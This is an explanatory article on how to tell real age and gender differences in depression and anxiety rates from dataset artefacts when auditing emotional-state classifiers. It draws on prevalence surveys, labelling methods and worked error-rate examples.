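# Age and gender differences in emotional-state classifiers: telling population differences from dataset artefacts

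## What these classifiers infer, and five ways a group gap can arise

An emotional-state classifier is a computer model that takes what a person has written or said and outputs a mental-health condition such as depression, a level of distress, or an emotion such as sadness. Researchers train most of these classifiers on social media posts, and others on interview transcripts, clinical notes or messages to a therapist. Developers hope to use them to identify earlier who needs help, to track the mood of whole populations, or to adapt the support an app or service offers each user.

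A classifier's output often differs between groups. It may flag women as depressed more often than men, or miss more depressed people in one age group than in another. Part of the gap may be real, because some conditions are more common in some groups. Part may come from how the training data was collected and who was counted as depressed. These two sources need opposite responses, because removing a real difference hides illness, while leaving an artefact uncorrected sends help to the wrong people.

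### From a post to a flag

Suppose a student writes: "Third week without sleep. I go to lectures and feel nothing." A program first turns the post into features, which are numbers that describe it. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, used a typical set for Twitter users. It held word frequencies, averaged word embeddings (lists of 200 numbers that place words of similar meaning close together), counts of words in categories such as anger or first-person pronouns, and 50 topics that an algorithm had found in the tweets. A logistic regression then gives every feature a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

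score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here the x's are the features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the scores agree as closely as possible with the labels, which are the answers that come with the training data. Someone then sets a threshold. If it is 0.5 and the student's post scores 0.62, the system flags the post. Lowering the threshold catches more people who are ill but also flags more who are well.

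Newer classifiers follow the same sequence, but parts of it are hidden. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared two of them on DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews about psychological distress. Mental-RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on mental-health text, classified overlapping 300-word pieces of each interview, and a majority vote over the pieces determined the interview's label. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, received the transcript with one to five labelled examples and answered 0 or 1. GPT-4o-mini still has a dividing line between the two answers, but users cannot set it directly.

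### Four kinds of label

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so "depressed" in its output means whatever it meant in that data. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues, 2025) surveys 59 English-language datasets published between 2019 and 2024. Twenty took their labels from self-reported diagnoses, 18 from annotators, five from questionnaires and one from medical records. At least nine more based their labels on which forum a person had posted in.

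Researchers find self-reported diagnoses by searching millions of posts for set phrases. Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018), in *SMHD*, searched Reddit for phrases such as "I was officially diagnosed with" and required the name of a condition within 40 characters. They excluded users who matched a negative pattern ("I was never clinically diagnosed") and deleted every post about mental health, so that a classifier would have to work from ordinary conversation. They matched each of the 20,406 diagnosed users with at least nine controls who had a similar number of posts and at least one forum in common. They did not use age or gender to choose the controls.

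Cohan and colleagues checked 500 matching posts by hand, and all but 18 reported a diagnosis. The search is therefore good at finding people who claim a diagnosis, but Bucur and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the claims or knows the mental health of the controls. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) accordingly treats disclosure as a social media action, and cites earlier work in which models trained on such labels did poorly on clinically diagnosed patients.

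Posting in a support forum is a label that is even easier to collect, and it is still used. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) collected posts from r/depression, r/anxiety and similar forums, searched them for self-identification, and compared them with posts from r/politics, r/sports and r/travel. It excluded users who had posted in both groups of forums. The two sets of posts differ in topic and length as well as in the writers' mental state, and a model can separate many of them by detecting talk about travel. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) lists both forum membership and self-declared diagnosis among measures with poor validity.

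Questionnaires come closer to clinical practice. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) asks how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and researchers usually treat 10 or more as a positive screen. DAIC-WOZ uses the PHQ-8, which leaves out the item on self-harm and suicidality and so runs from 0 to 24, as *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries* explains.

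A score of 10 is a reason to look further and does not amount to a diagnosis. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, start from a pooled analysis in which this cut-off caught 85% of people whom an interviewer judged depressed and wrongly caught 15% of the rest. The share of people above the cut-off is the sum of both groups:

share above cut-off = 0.85 × P + 0.15 × (1 − P)

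where P is the true share with depression. If P is 5%, the questionnaire picks out 18.5% of the population, most of them wrongly. In the large US health survey that Köse and colleagues analysed, 788 of 8,301 people (9.5%) scored 10 or more. That is less than the 15% that false alarms alone should have produced, so the PHQ-9 must make fewer of them in the general population than in the studies that tested it. The accuracy of a questionnaire depends on who fills it in. A yes-or-no label also discards severity: scores of 9 and 10 fall on opposite sides, while 10 and 27 become the same thing.

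The last common label is an annotator's judgement. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist marked individual sentences in Reddit posts for the nine depression symptoms in the American diagnostic manual. Other projects use graduate students or laypeople. Even an expert sees only the text, so a person who conceals distress will appear well.

Datasets with better labels usually cover fewer people. In the survey by Bucur and colleagues, one dataset with completed questionnaires covers 20 users, and one with self-reported diagnoses covers 205,000. Text from outside social media partly avoids this trade-off. In *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media*, Puspo, Bucur and colleagues (2026) found 45 such datasets. Many come from clinics and have labels based on diagnostic manuals or clinical scales, but privacy rules restrict access to many of the 45.

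### Counting the errors

All the usual measures of performance are calculated from four counts. The table below shows invented counts for a classifier applied to 1,000 women and 1,000 men, in a population where the condition is twice as common among women.

| | Has the condition, flagged | Has the condition, missed | Does not have it, flagged | Does not have it, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
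| Women | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 |
| Men | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition, here 20% of women and 10% of men. A dataset's base rates can be far from the population's. The true positive rate is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, which is 160 of 200 women, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags, which is 80 of 800 women, or 10%.

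Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Of the 240 women flagged, 160 have it, so precision is 67%. F1 combines precision (p) and the true positive rate (t) as 2pt / (p + t), which is 0.73 here. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of healthy people who are not flagged, which is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

The true positive rate, false positive rate and balanced accuracy are the same for men, but precision drops to 47% and F1 to 0.59, solely because fewer men have the condition.

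### Flagged more often, or wrong more often

The invented classifier flags 24% of women and 17% of men, although it is wrong equally often in both groups. A difference in these predicted rates therefore does not by itself establish an error gap, which is a difference in how often the model is wrong.

In real data the two can even point in opposite directions. The interviews that Junias and colleagues analysed include 85 women, 23 of them (27%) depressed by the PHQ-8, and 101 men, 19 of them (19%) depressed. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached a true positive rate of 0.81 for women and 0.74 for men, and a balanced accuracy of 0.79 and 0.69. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 23% for women and 36% for men. At the dataset's base rates, the model would flag roughly 39% of the women and 43% of the men. It would flag a larger share of the men, although fewer of them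 are depressed, and still miss a larger share of those who are. With only 19 depressed men, though, each one changes the men's true positive rate by about five percentage points, so the seven-point gap between women and men amounts to little more than one person.

A gap in error rates can also look like a difference in feeling. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, tested emotion classifiers on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where writers tag each post with their own mood. In all 18 combinations of model and sentiment in their pre-registered analysis, the classifier mislabelled men's posts more often, calling negative posts positive or the reverse. Suppose equal shares of women and men are sad, and a classifier misses 20% of the sad women and 28% of the sad men. The share of women it labels sad will then be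 11% higher than the share of men (0.80 / 0.72). Smirnov and colleagues found distortions of more than 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag they examined.

Equal predicted rates do not guarantee a sound model either. In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) found that the output of their speech models only partly reproduced the group differences in the anxiety and depression labels.

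### Five sources of a gap

1. The base rate differs. Aguirre and colleagues cite two national surveys in which US women had depression almost twice as often as men, so an accurate classifier would flag more women.
2. People express distress differently. In the same team's Twitter data, women tended to use first-person pronouns in more of their tweets than men did, depressed or not, so a count of "I" and "me" starts from a different level in each group.
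3. Some people are likelier than others to enter the dataset. If older men seldom announce a diagnosis in public, a search for announcements will find few of them, however many are ill.
4. The labels are less accurate, or mean something different, in one group. When annotators guessed a writer's emotion from a short description of an event, Smirnov and colleagues found 27.8% of the guesses wrong for men and 23.6% for women.
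5. The model uses age or gender as a shortcut. If most of the depressed writers in the training data are young women, the words "my boyfriend" or "exam week" can raise the score of someone who is perfectly well.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes several of these causes more formally, using chest X-rays as its example. More of the men in a dataset may have the disease, doctors may diagnose one group later so that the disease looks more severe, or hospitals may apply different criteria to different groups. Each of these leads a classifier trained in the ordinary way to rely on the patient's sex. Someone who finds that a text classifier uses gender therefore still needs to work out which of the other causes led it to do so.

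An error gap between groups does not prove a fault. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) says that when groups show a condition differently, it is not guaranteed to be equally predictable in all of them. If depressed men really put less of their state into words than depressed women do, a classifier may miss more of them, even with perfect labels and a balanced dataset.

### Confounding and proxies

The hardest cases are those in which a real difference and an artefact produce the same pattern. This is called confounding, in which the effect of age or gender is mixed with the effect of how the data were assembled.

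A dataset can link women to depression in two ways. The first is a real difference. If depression is more common among women, more of them will be labelled depressed. The second is the source of the posts. If researchers take their depressed users from one forum and their controls from another, and the first forum has a larger share of women, the depressed group will contain more women even if the condition is equally common in both genders. When both are present, a count of women and men under each label shows only their combined effect. The same problem can arise with age, for example if the depressed users come from a student support forum and the controls from one about retirement.

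More data of the same kind will not show which route produced a gap. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that opposing causal accounts can always fit one dataset equally well, so every measure of bias depends on assumptions about how the data arose. Evidence has to come from outside the dataset, through a population survey, a record of how people entered the dataset, or a second dataset with a different design.

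Deleting the gender column does not help much, because other features act as proxies for it. The clearest example is pitch in speech. Women and men differ in pitch largely because their vocal folds and vocal tracts differ in size, but several of the studies that Yang and colleagues review also found that pitch rises with anxiety. Removing pitch from a model therefore removes both a cue to gender and a sign of distress. Pronouns in text may also be linked to both. The classifiers that Smirnov and colleagues tested had no information about the writers' gender beyond the posts themselves, and the error gap still appeared.

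### How studies record gender and age

Most studies record gender as two categories, often assigned by software. TalkLife users could choose "nonbinary" or write in their own term, but Smirnov and colleagues had too few such posts to analyse. Aguirre and colleagues trained a program that guessed gender from tweets correctly 83.3% of the time. With one person in six misclassified at random, a true gap of 12 percentage points between groups of equal size would shrink to about 8.

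The gender program's errors are probably not random, since it and the depression classifier work from the same words. To guard against this, Aguirre and colleagues kept only users whose gender the program assigned with more than 95% confidence. In a separate check, they ran the two programs on different halves of each person's tweets, and the depression models performed similarly whether or not the tweets were split. However, the confidence filter tends to drop people whose writing doesn't match the program's patterns for their gender.

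Age gets less attention. Aguirre and colleagues used Twitter datasets that included ages, again guessed by software, but analysed only gender and race. Junias and colleagues made the same choice, and Smirnov and colleagues looked at gender alone. None of the three teams reports errors by age.

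## Establishing what age and gender differences to expect

Anyone checking a classifier should write down a figure for comparison before seeing its output. In recent surveys, the ratio of women to men ranges from about 1.3 to 2.4, depending on the condition, the age group and how the questions were asked. Someone who already knows that a model flags twice as many women as men can therefore easily find a survey that appears to support that result.

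### Depression and anxiety in women and men

The newest official US figures come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a random sample of people living outside institutions. In *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, Brody and Hughes (2025) counted as depressed anyone aged 12 or over who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 between August 2021 and August 2023. By this measure, 16.0% of females and 10.1% of males were depressed, a ratio of 1.58. They weighted the answers to correct for unequal chances of selection and for nonresponse.

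England has a comparable survey that uses a different instrument. NHS England describes it as a probability sample of people aged 16 and over in residential households. *Common mental health conditions*, by Liubertiene, Sloman and colleagues, reports the results for 2023/4. Interviewers asked about 14 kinds of symptom, and an algorithm turned the answers into diagnoses for the past week. By this method, an estimated 4.5% of women had depression, with a 95% confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true figure) of 3.7% to 5.5%. The estimate for men was 3.1% (2.4% to 3.9%).

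*Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) provides worldwide figures. It uses a statistical model that draws on about 2,000 sources on prevalence. For countries with few surveys, the model estimates rates partly from data for the rest of their region. SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health services, provides 2024 figures for anxiety in the United States.

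| Source | Who and what | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brody and Hughes | US, 12 and over, PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 16.0% | 10.1% | 1.58 |
| Liubertiene and colleagues | England, 16 and over, depression | 4.5% (3.7–5.5) | 3.1% (2.4–3.9) | 1.45 |
| GBD collaborators | World, major depression | 3.4% (2.8–4.2) | 2.2% (1.8–2.8) | 1.56 |
| SAMHSA | US, 18 and over, moderate or severe anxiety symptoms | 8.5% | 6.2% | 1.37 |
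| Liubertiene and colleagues | England, 16 and over, generalised anxiety disorder | 8.9% (7.8–10.2) | 5.7% (4.7–6.8) | 1.56 |
| GBD collaborators | World, any anxiety disorder | 7.0% (5.5–9.0) | 4.4% (3.4–5.8) | 1.59 |

Prevalence varies much more between surveys than the ratio of women to men does. The American figure for depression in women is three and a half times the English one, but the American figure counts PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more, while the English one counts diagnoses. A classifier trained on PHQ-9 scores should therefore flag far more people than one trained on diagnoses, even if both work perfectly. The gender gap also depends on the condition. In England, phobias, obsessive compulsive disorder and panic disorder were about equally common in women and men, so a large gender gap in a panic classifier's results would need explaining.

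It is hard to tell whether the US ratio has changed. The two surveys that Aguirre and colleagues relied on, both published in 2018, gave 1.89 for adults with a high PHQ-9 score and 1.86 for adults who met the diagnostic criteria for major depression. The new figure of 1.58 includes teenagers, but they do not explain the drop, because the ratio among 12- to 19-year-olds is 2.17 and leaving them out would lower the overall figure further. A change in procedure may have contributed. Since 2021, participants have answered the depression questions alone, on a computer that reads them aloud, and some men may admit to more symptoms in that setting.

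The general rise in depression also lowers the ratio of women's to men's rates, because a similar gap in percentage points gives a smaller ratio when both rates are higher. Aguirre and colleagues report that 8.1% of US adults have depression. With equal numbers of women and men, a ratio of 1.89 then implies rates of about 10.6% for women and 5.6% for men, a difference of 5.0 percentage points. In the newest survey, both rates are higher and the difference is 5.9 points, so the absolute gap has not narrowed.

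Data from other countries add little support for a real fall. In the worldwide model, the ratio for major depression was 1.51 in 1990 and 1.56 in 2023. The English ratio is 1.45, but treating the two published intervals as independent gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 2.0, which includes 1.89. For current US data, a ratio of about 1.6 is a sensible starting point and is best reported with the gap in percentage points.

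### Age changes the expected gender gap

Depression is now most common among young people. Brody and Hughes found it in 19.2% of 12- to 19-year-olds and 8.7% of people aged 60 and over. Girls account for most of the excess among teenagers. The rate for females falls from 26.5% at ages 12 to 19 to 19.0% at 20 to 39 and 10.6% at 60 and over. For males, it is 12.2% at ages 12 to 19 and 14.3% at 20 to 39, a difference that could be due to chance.

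A single gender ratio for all ages therefore hides large differences between age groups. Teenage girls have more than twice the rate of teenage boys, while at ages 20 to 39 women's rate is only 1.33 times men's, and the difference is not statistically significant. A US government table, *Adolescent depression*, shows an even wider gap among 12- to 17-year-olds in 2022, when 28.0% of girls and 11.5% of boys had had a major depressive episode in the past year. The rate for both genders together rose from 13.0% at ages 12 and 13 to 23.8% at 16 and 17.

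Liubertiene and colleagues found a similar split in England. Among women, depression fell from 7.4% at ages 16 to 24 to 2.5% at 75 and over, while among men it had no clear relation to age. But each age band had few participants, and the interval for the youngest women runs from 3.8% to 14.1%.

Anxiety rates differ more by age than by gender. SAMHSA reports moderate or severe symptoms in 14.5% of adults aged 18 to 25, 9.0% of those aged 26 to 49 and 3.9% of those aged 50 or older. The rate in the youngest group is 3.7 times that in the oldest, while the rate among women is 1.37 times that among men. Checking an anxiety classifier only for gender differences therefore misses the larger difference, which is by age.

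The age pattern is also recent. *Depression in the U.S. Household Population, 2009-2012* (Pratt and Brody, 2014) reported that depression was more common at ages 40 to 59. In England, generalised anxiety disorder among 16- to 24-year-olds rose from 1.1% in 2000 to 7.6% in 2023/4. Liubertiene and colleagues think the increases in anxiety and depression are largely real, though they allow that greater awareness and less stigma may have changed how people answer.

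Changes in age patterns over time matter because many text datasets are old. One of the two datasets that Aguirre and colleagues used contains tweets from 2008 to 2013. If a model trained on those tweets gave middle-aged people the highest scores, it would look badly wrong against today's rates, but it might have correctly learned the pattern from when the tweets were written. The expected differences should come from a survey of the same years as the text. If the model will also run on new posts, a second set of expected differences should come from current rates.

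### How groups describe the same state

Even two groups with the same rate of distress may express it in different words. A model can also mistake a group's ordinary way of writing for distress. Sikström, Pålsson Höök and Kjell (2023) warn in *Precise language responses versus easy rating scales* that a model may come to treat female-sounding language as evidence of anxiety.

Among people in the US survey who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, 31.5% of females and 31.0% of males reported that their symptoms made work, home or social life very or extremely difficult. These similar percentages give no sign that the higher rate among women arises because the questionnaire picks up milder cases in them. However, the comparison leaves out everyone who scored below 10, so it does not show whether the PHQ-9 finds depressed men as reliably as depressed women.

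The most direct evidence on age and language concerns transfer, meaning how well a model trained on one group works on another. Sikström, Pålsson Höök and Kjell (February 2023) mention then-unpublished work in which models trained on older people did better on younger people than models trained on younger people did on older people. In that work, published in July 2023 as *Assessment of depression and anxiety in young and old*, Sikström, Kelmendi and Persson asked 876 people online to describe their mental health, sleep, energy and so on in single words, about 42 per person. They recruited half of the participants by screening for depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

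A program turned each answer into 512 numbers that represent its meaning. A regression used these numbers to predict the person's scores on the PHQ-9, on a similar questionnaire for anxiety and on two scales of wellbeing. The team split the participants at the median age of 32.5, trained models on each half and tested them on both. Models trained on the older half gave better predictions for both age groups. Accuracy also depended on the combination of training group and test group, and the team concluded that the two age groups need different models. But a developer gains nothing from a separate model for younger people if the model trained on older people predicts younger people's scores better.

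Sikström and colleagues suggest that older people choose more informative words. This is plausible, but their statistical test overstates the evidence. It treats the 68 models per condition (17 sets of answers times four scales) as separate observations, although all of them come from the same few hundred people. "Older" here also means 33 and up. The participants' average age was 35.5 and few were elderly, so the study has little bearing on whether a model trained on young adults works for a 75-year-old. It may not, because the research the team reviews indicates that late-life depression has different causes and symptoms from depression in younger adults and more often accompanies other illness. Clinicians also have a separate questionnaire for it, the Geriatric Depression Scale.

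The study is a poor guide to which words to expect from which age group. Its abstract links depression and loneliness to the older half of participants, and anxiety and money to the younger half. But its results section links anxiety words to the older half, and words for depression and stress to the younger half. In a separate count of word categories, older participants used more words about money and fewer about anxiety, but these correlations were below 0.1 in size. The most reliable finding was that older participants used slightly more words about thinking and insight.

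Older participants had lower PHQ-9 scores, and the language-based measure also rated them as less depressed, as it should. But a small part of the age difference remained after the team controlled for PHQ-9 score (a correlation of −0.08). The team takes this to mean that language adds information that the questionnaire lacks. It could also mean that the measure gives people lower depression scores because they sound older, which would be an error gap. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the measure with an independent measure of depression, such as a clinical interview.

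### From national rates to one platform

A national rate averages over the whole population, and no platform has the same mix of users. Nobody had an estimate of how common depression was on Twitter, so Aguirre and colleagues took the national ratios, assumed equal numbers of women and men among US users, and calculated the makeup of a representative group of depressed users. With a female-to-male ratio of 1.89, women should make up 1.89 / 2.89, or 65%, of the group, but both of their datasets had a higher share of women.

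Their calculation left out age, which can change the answer considerably. At current US rates, and with equal numbers of each gender, women would make up 57% of the depressed users on a platform where everyone is between 20 and 39. On a platform for teenagers, girls would make up 68%.

A better expectation uses a separate rate for each combination of age and gender. For each gender g, it is a weighted average over the age bands a:

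expected rate for g = Σ (share of g's users who are in band a × national rate for g in band a)

Each age and gender group's share of users can come from registration data or a survey of the platform's users. This example uses an invented platform with 10,000 users, all under 40, and the rates from Brody and Hughes.

| Users | Number | National rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, 12–19 | 4,200 | 26.5% | 1,113 |
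| Female, 20–39 | 1,800 | 19.0% | 342 |
| Male, 12–19 | 1,200 | 12.2% | 146 |
| Male, 20–39 | 2,800 | 14.3% | 400 |

The expected rate is 24.3% for female users (1,455 of 6,000) and 13.7% for male users (547 of 4,000), a ratio of 1.77. The female rate is higher than the national rate because the platform has many teenage girls. Someone who compared the classifier with the national rates of 16.0% for women and 10.1% for men would wrongly conclude that it flags far too many women.

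From the same table, we would expect 23.3% of teenagers and 16.1% of users aged 20 to 39 on this platform to have depression. Among male users, however, the expected rate is slightly lower for teenagers. A classifier that gives teenage boys much higher scores than men in their twenties could therefore match the overall age gap and still be wrong about boys.

A classifier that makes mistakes will flag a different share of users than these expected rates of depression. Suppose it catches 80% of people who are depressed and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, in both genders. It will flag 0.80 × 24.3% + 0.10 × 75.7%, or 27.0%, of the female users and 19.6% of the male users. The female-to-male ratio drops from 1.77 to 1.38, although the classifier has the same error rates for both genders, because false alarms add more to the group with fewer cases. A flagged ratio below the expected one therefore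 doesn't prove that the classifier is worse at detecting depression in women.

The calculation should also include the survey's uncertainty. For a service used only by English women aged 16 to 24, the expected rate of depression is 7.4%, but anything from 3.8% to 14.1% is compatible with the survey. Repeating the calculation with the low and high ends of each interval shows how far an observed rate must be from the expected rate before the difference is meaningful. The worldwide model is less useful for this purpose than its detail suggests, because some of that detail is assumed. Where a study gave rates by age and rates by sex but no combined figures, the GBD collaborators used the study's sex ratio to split the age-specific rates.

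Age and gender are not always enough to predict the rates to expect on a platform. In England, 23.7% of employed women and 12.3% of employed men had a common mental health condition (a group that covers depression and the anxiety disorders), compared with 39.8% of unemployed women and 40.1% of unemployed men. One would therefore expect women to have nearly twice the rate of men on a professional networking site, but no gap on a forum for people looking for work. Income also matters. In the US survey, females in the poorest families had three times the depression rate of those in the richest, and the pattern for males was similar. If a platform has data on its users' employment or income, it can add them to the weighting, provided the survey has enough people in each smaller group.

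The population rate also has to measure the same thing as the dataset's label. Many datasets use self-reported diagnoses. In a survey by Liubertiene and colleagues, 39.3% of women and 22.1% of men reported that a professional had at some time diagnosed them with a common mental health condition. That ratio is 1.78, compared with 1.57 for the conditions that the survey interview detected. The expected ratio shifts further for datasets of messages to a therapist. Brody and Hughes found that 43.0% of depressed females and 33.2% of depressed males had received counselling or therapy in the past year. Multiplying by the rates of depression gives 6.9% of all females and 3.4% of all males, so there should be about two females for every male among people who are both depressed and in therapy.

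Applying national rates to a platform assumes that a 25-year-old woman on it is as likely to be depressed as a 25-year-old woman anywhere else. That may be roughly true of a general social network, but it is false of a peer-support forum, which people join because they are unwell. Men may also put off joining until they are more unwell than the women who join. Weighting by age and gender cannot correct for this. The platform would have to give a questionnaire to a random sample of its own users, and until it does, the national rates are a weak guide even to the direction of the gap.

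## Auditing who entered the dataset

A survey gives the gap between groups to expect in a population, but a classifier learns from a dataset, which may contain very different people. An auditor first checks how the researchers found the people labelled as ill (the cases) and those labelled as well (the controls), and how they obtained everyone's age and gender. The auditor then counts people by group and label, and needs the earlier information to interpret the counts.

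Published studies often make this audit hard. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies, most of them about depression. About 80% used non-probability sampling, typically by filtering posts for keywords, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to be selected. Roughly two thirds used Twitter, many gave little demographic detail, and none had a sample that fully represented social media users. Documentation is only somewhat better outside social media, where just over half of the datasets that Puspo and colleagues reviewed include age and gender.

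### How the cases were found

Many social media datasets count people as cases if they write about having the illness. A search for "I have been diagnosed with depression" finds people who are depressed, have seen a professional, use the platform and choose to make the diagnosis public. Any of these requirements can over-represent one group. In England, diagnosis over-represents women: the gap between women and men is larger for past diagnoses than for conditions detected in the survey interview.

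Checking the matches by hand does not solve this, because it cannot add the depressed people who never wrote the phrase. For CLPsych, the smaller of the two Twitter datasets that Aguirre and colleagues analysed, a team of clinical and computational researchers read the disclosures and removed those that were not genuine. Aguirre and colleagues warn that the dataset still probably over-represents people who are vocal about their condition.

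The choice of search phrases also affects who enters the dataset. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Depression Trend on Twitter during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, searched 41.3 million tweets and the profiles of the people who posted them, and found 2,575 cases. Some had tweeted that they suffered from depression, and others had described themselves in their profiles with words such as "depression survivor". If young women describe themselves this way more often than older men, the profile search will add more young women. An auditor can check for this by recording which phrase was used to identify each case and comparing the phrases across age and gender groups.

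### How the controls were found

Even randomly drawn controls usually have to meet some criteria. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,575 other users at random, but only from people who had used no depression-related term in their profile or their last 200 tweets. Many people mention depression without having it, so if women mention it more than men do, this rule removes more healthy women than healthy men and leaves too few women among the controls. Counting the excluded users by gender would show whether this happened.

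Controls chosen by topic can distort the comparison in either direction. *MATCHA* (2026), a dataset from the Chinese platform Weibo, took its cases from communities devoted to particular disorders and its controls from people who had used one of 20 everyday keywords, such as "breakfast" and "shopping". If women post more about shopping, they will be overrepresented among the controls, and the dataset will understate how much more common depression is among women.

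Age can enter in the same way. For an entry to eRisk, a competition in detecting mental-health risks from text, *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) used 1,782 posts from r/depression and, as controls, 975 from r/AdviceForTeens. The team wanted controls who also wrote about feelings, so that sadness alone would not separate the two sets. But this choice makes teenagers the healthy group. A classifier can then learn to treat mentions of parents and homework as signs of health, although US teenagers have a higher rate of depression than any older age group. The team removed the forums' names from the posts, but that does not remove the vocabulary typical of teenagers.

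Cases and controls can also come from different periods. In a Twitter dataset that Shen and colleagues published in 2017, the depressed users' posts run from 2009 to 2016, while the controls' posts date from December 2016, according to *NarrationDep* (2024). Any change in who used Twitter over those years therefore appears in the data as a difference between depressed and healthy people. *WPG-MoE* (2026) still trains on a version of this dataset, with an average of 161 posts per depressed user and 550 per control. Software that guesses age or gender from text therefore has, on average, more than three times as many posts to work with for a control as for a case.

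### How age and gender were obtained

Age and gender may come from official records, users' own statements, photos and names, or software that guesses them from text. Even records can be ambiguous. *Before the Labels* (2026), an audit of hospital notes on suicidality, found a transgender patient listed as female, which did not match the database's definition of gender as genotypical sex.

Users' own statements look more reliable, but people who state their age are not a random subset. In *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health*, Yazdavar, Mahdavinejad and colleagues (2019) studied 8,770 Twitter users, including 3,981 whom two human judges had confirmed as showing depression. They searched profiles for patterns such as "17 years old" and found an age for 822 of the depressed users (20.6%) and 239 of the 4,789 controls (5.0%). Depressed users also stated their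 gender more often (23%, about twice the share of controls).

Depressed users make up 45% of the full dataset but 77% of the people with a known age, so any analysis by age starts from a much higher base rate. The odds of being labelled depressed are about five times as high for users who give an age, whatever that age is, as for users who don't. A classifier that reads profiles could learn this, and it would then give higher scores to age groups that state their age more often.

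The search method may have created part of the pattern. The depressed users came from a set of self-declared profiles that the lead author and others had built in 2017 using a list of 1,500 terms related to depression. An empty profile would almost always keep someone out of the depressed group, but not out of the control group. The median stated age was 17 among depressed users and 19 among controls. Yazdavar and colleagues suggest that depressed users may really be younger, or that young depressed people may be more willing to give their age, but stated ages alone cannot show which explanation is right.

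Using profile photos to identify gender also excludes some groups more than others. Software identified gender from these photos with at least 90% accuracy in both groups, but only 4% of the depressed users showed their face in them, compared with 12% of controls.

In *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024) trained models to guess writers' age and gender from the text of blogs and online conversations. On new English text from the same collection, the best model identified gender correctly 79% of the time for blogs and 64% for conversations, where chance would give 50%. When they trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other, the best results fell to 69% for blogs and 55% for conversations. For age, most models did no better across collections than always guessing the largest age group. The writers in the study were aged 13 to 17, 23 to 27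 or 33 to 47, so the results don't cover older people. Chen and colleagues left large language models to future work.

Their error analysis explains some of these failures. The model tended to mistake men who wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture for women, and women who wrote about games for men, because it had learned to use topics as proxies for gender. The same could happen in a depression dataset. If depressed people write more about relationships than controls do, and the software associates that topic with women, it will count too many of the depressed men as women.

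### Filling in the group-by-label table

Suppose a platform has 100,000 women and 100,000 men, and 16% of the women and 10% of the men are depressed. If 2% of the depressed women and 1% of the depressed men disclose it publicly (these rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones), researchers searching for disclosures find 320 women and 100 men. They then draw 420 controls at random, 210 of each gender. The table compares this dataset with the whole population and with a dataset whose controls match the gender mix of the cases.

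| | Women, depressed | Men, depressed | Women, control | Men, control | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 16,000 | 10,000 | 84,000 | 90,000 | 0.54 |
| Disclosed cases, random controls | 320 | 100 | 210 | 210 | 1.16 |
| Disclosed cases, matched controls | 320 | 100 | 320 | 100 | 0 |

The last column measures how strongly gender and label go together. The odds of being labelled depressed are the number of cases in a group divided by its number of controls. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives the odds ratio, and its natural logarithm is zero when gender and label are unrelated:

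log odds ratio = ln [(320 / 210) / (100 / 210)] = ln 3.2 = 1.16

The 3.2 is the product of two ratios. Women are 1.6 times as likely as men to be depressed, and depressed women are twice as likely as depressed men to disclose it. The table gives only the product, so an auditor needs outside data to separate the two. If the controls reflect the platform's users, dividing 3.2 by the ratio of women's to men's depression rates in a survey gives an estimate of the disclosure ratio. With the US ratio for ages 20 to 39 (1.33), depressed women would be 2.4 times as likely as depressed men to disclose. With the ratio for ages 12 to 19 (2.17), they would be 1.5 times as likely. An auditor who doesn't know the users' ages therefore can't say much about disclosure.

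Chance makes a difference between the dataset and the population harder to detect when the dataset is small. With the counts above, the 95% confidence interval for the log odds ratio runs from about 0.87 to 1.46, which excludes the population's 0.54. In a dataset one tenth the size, it would run from 0.2 to 2.1, so the same proportions could not show that the dataset differed from the population. The labels are also imperfect, because about 54 of the 420 randomly chosen controls would be depressed people who had not disclosed it.

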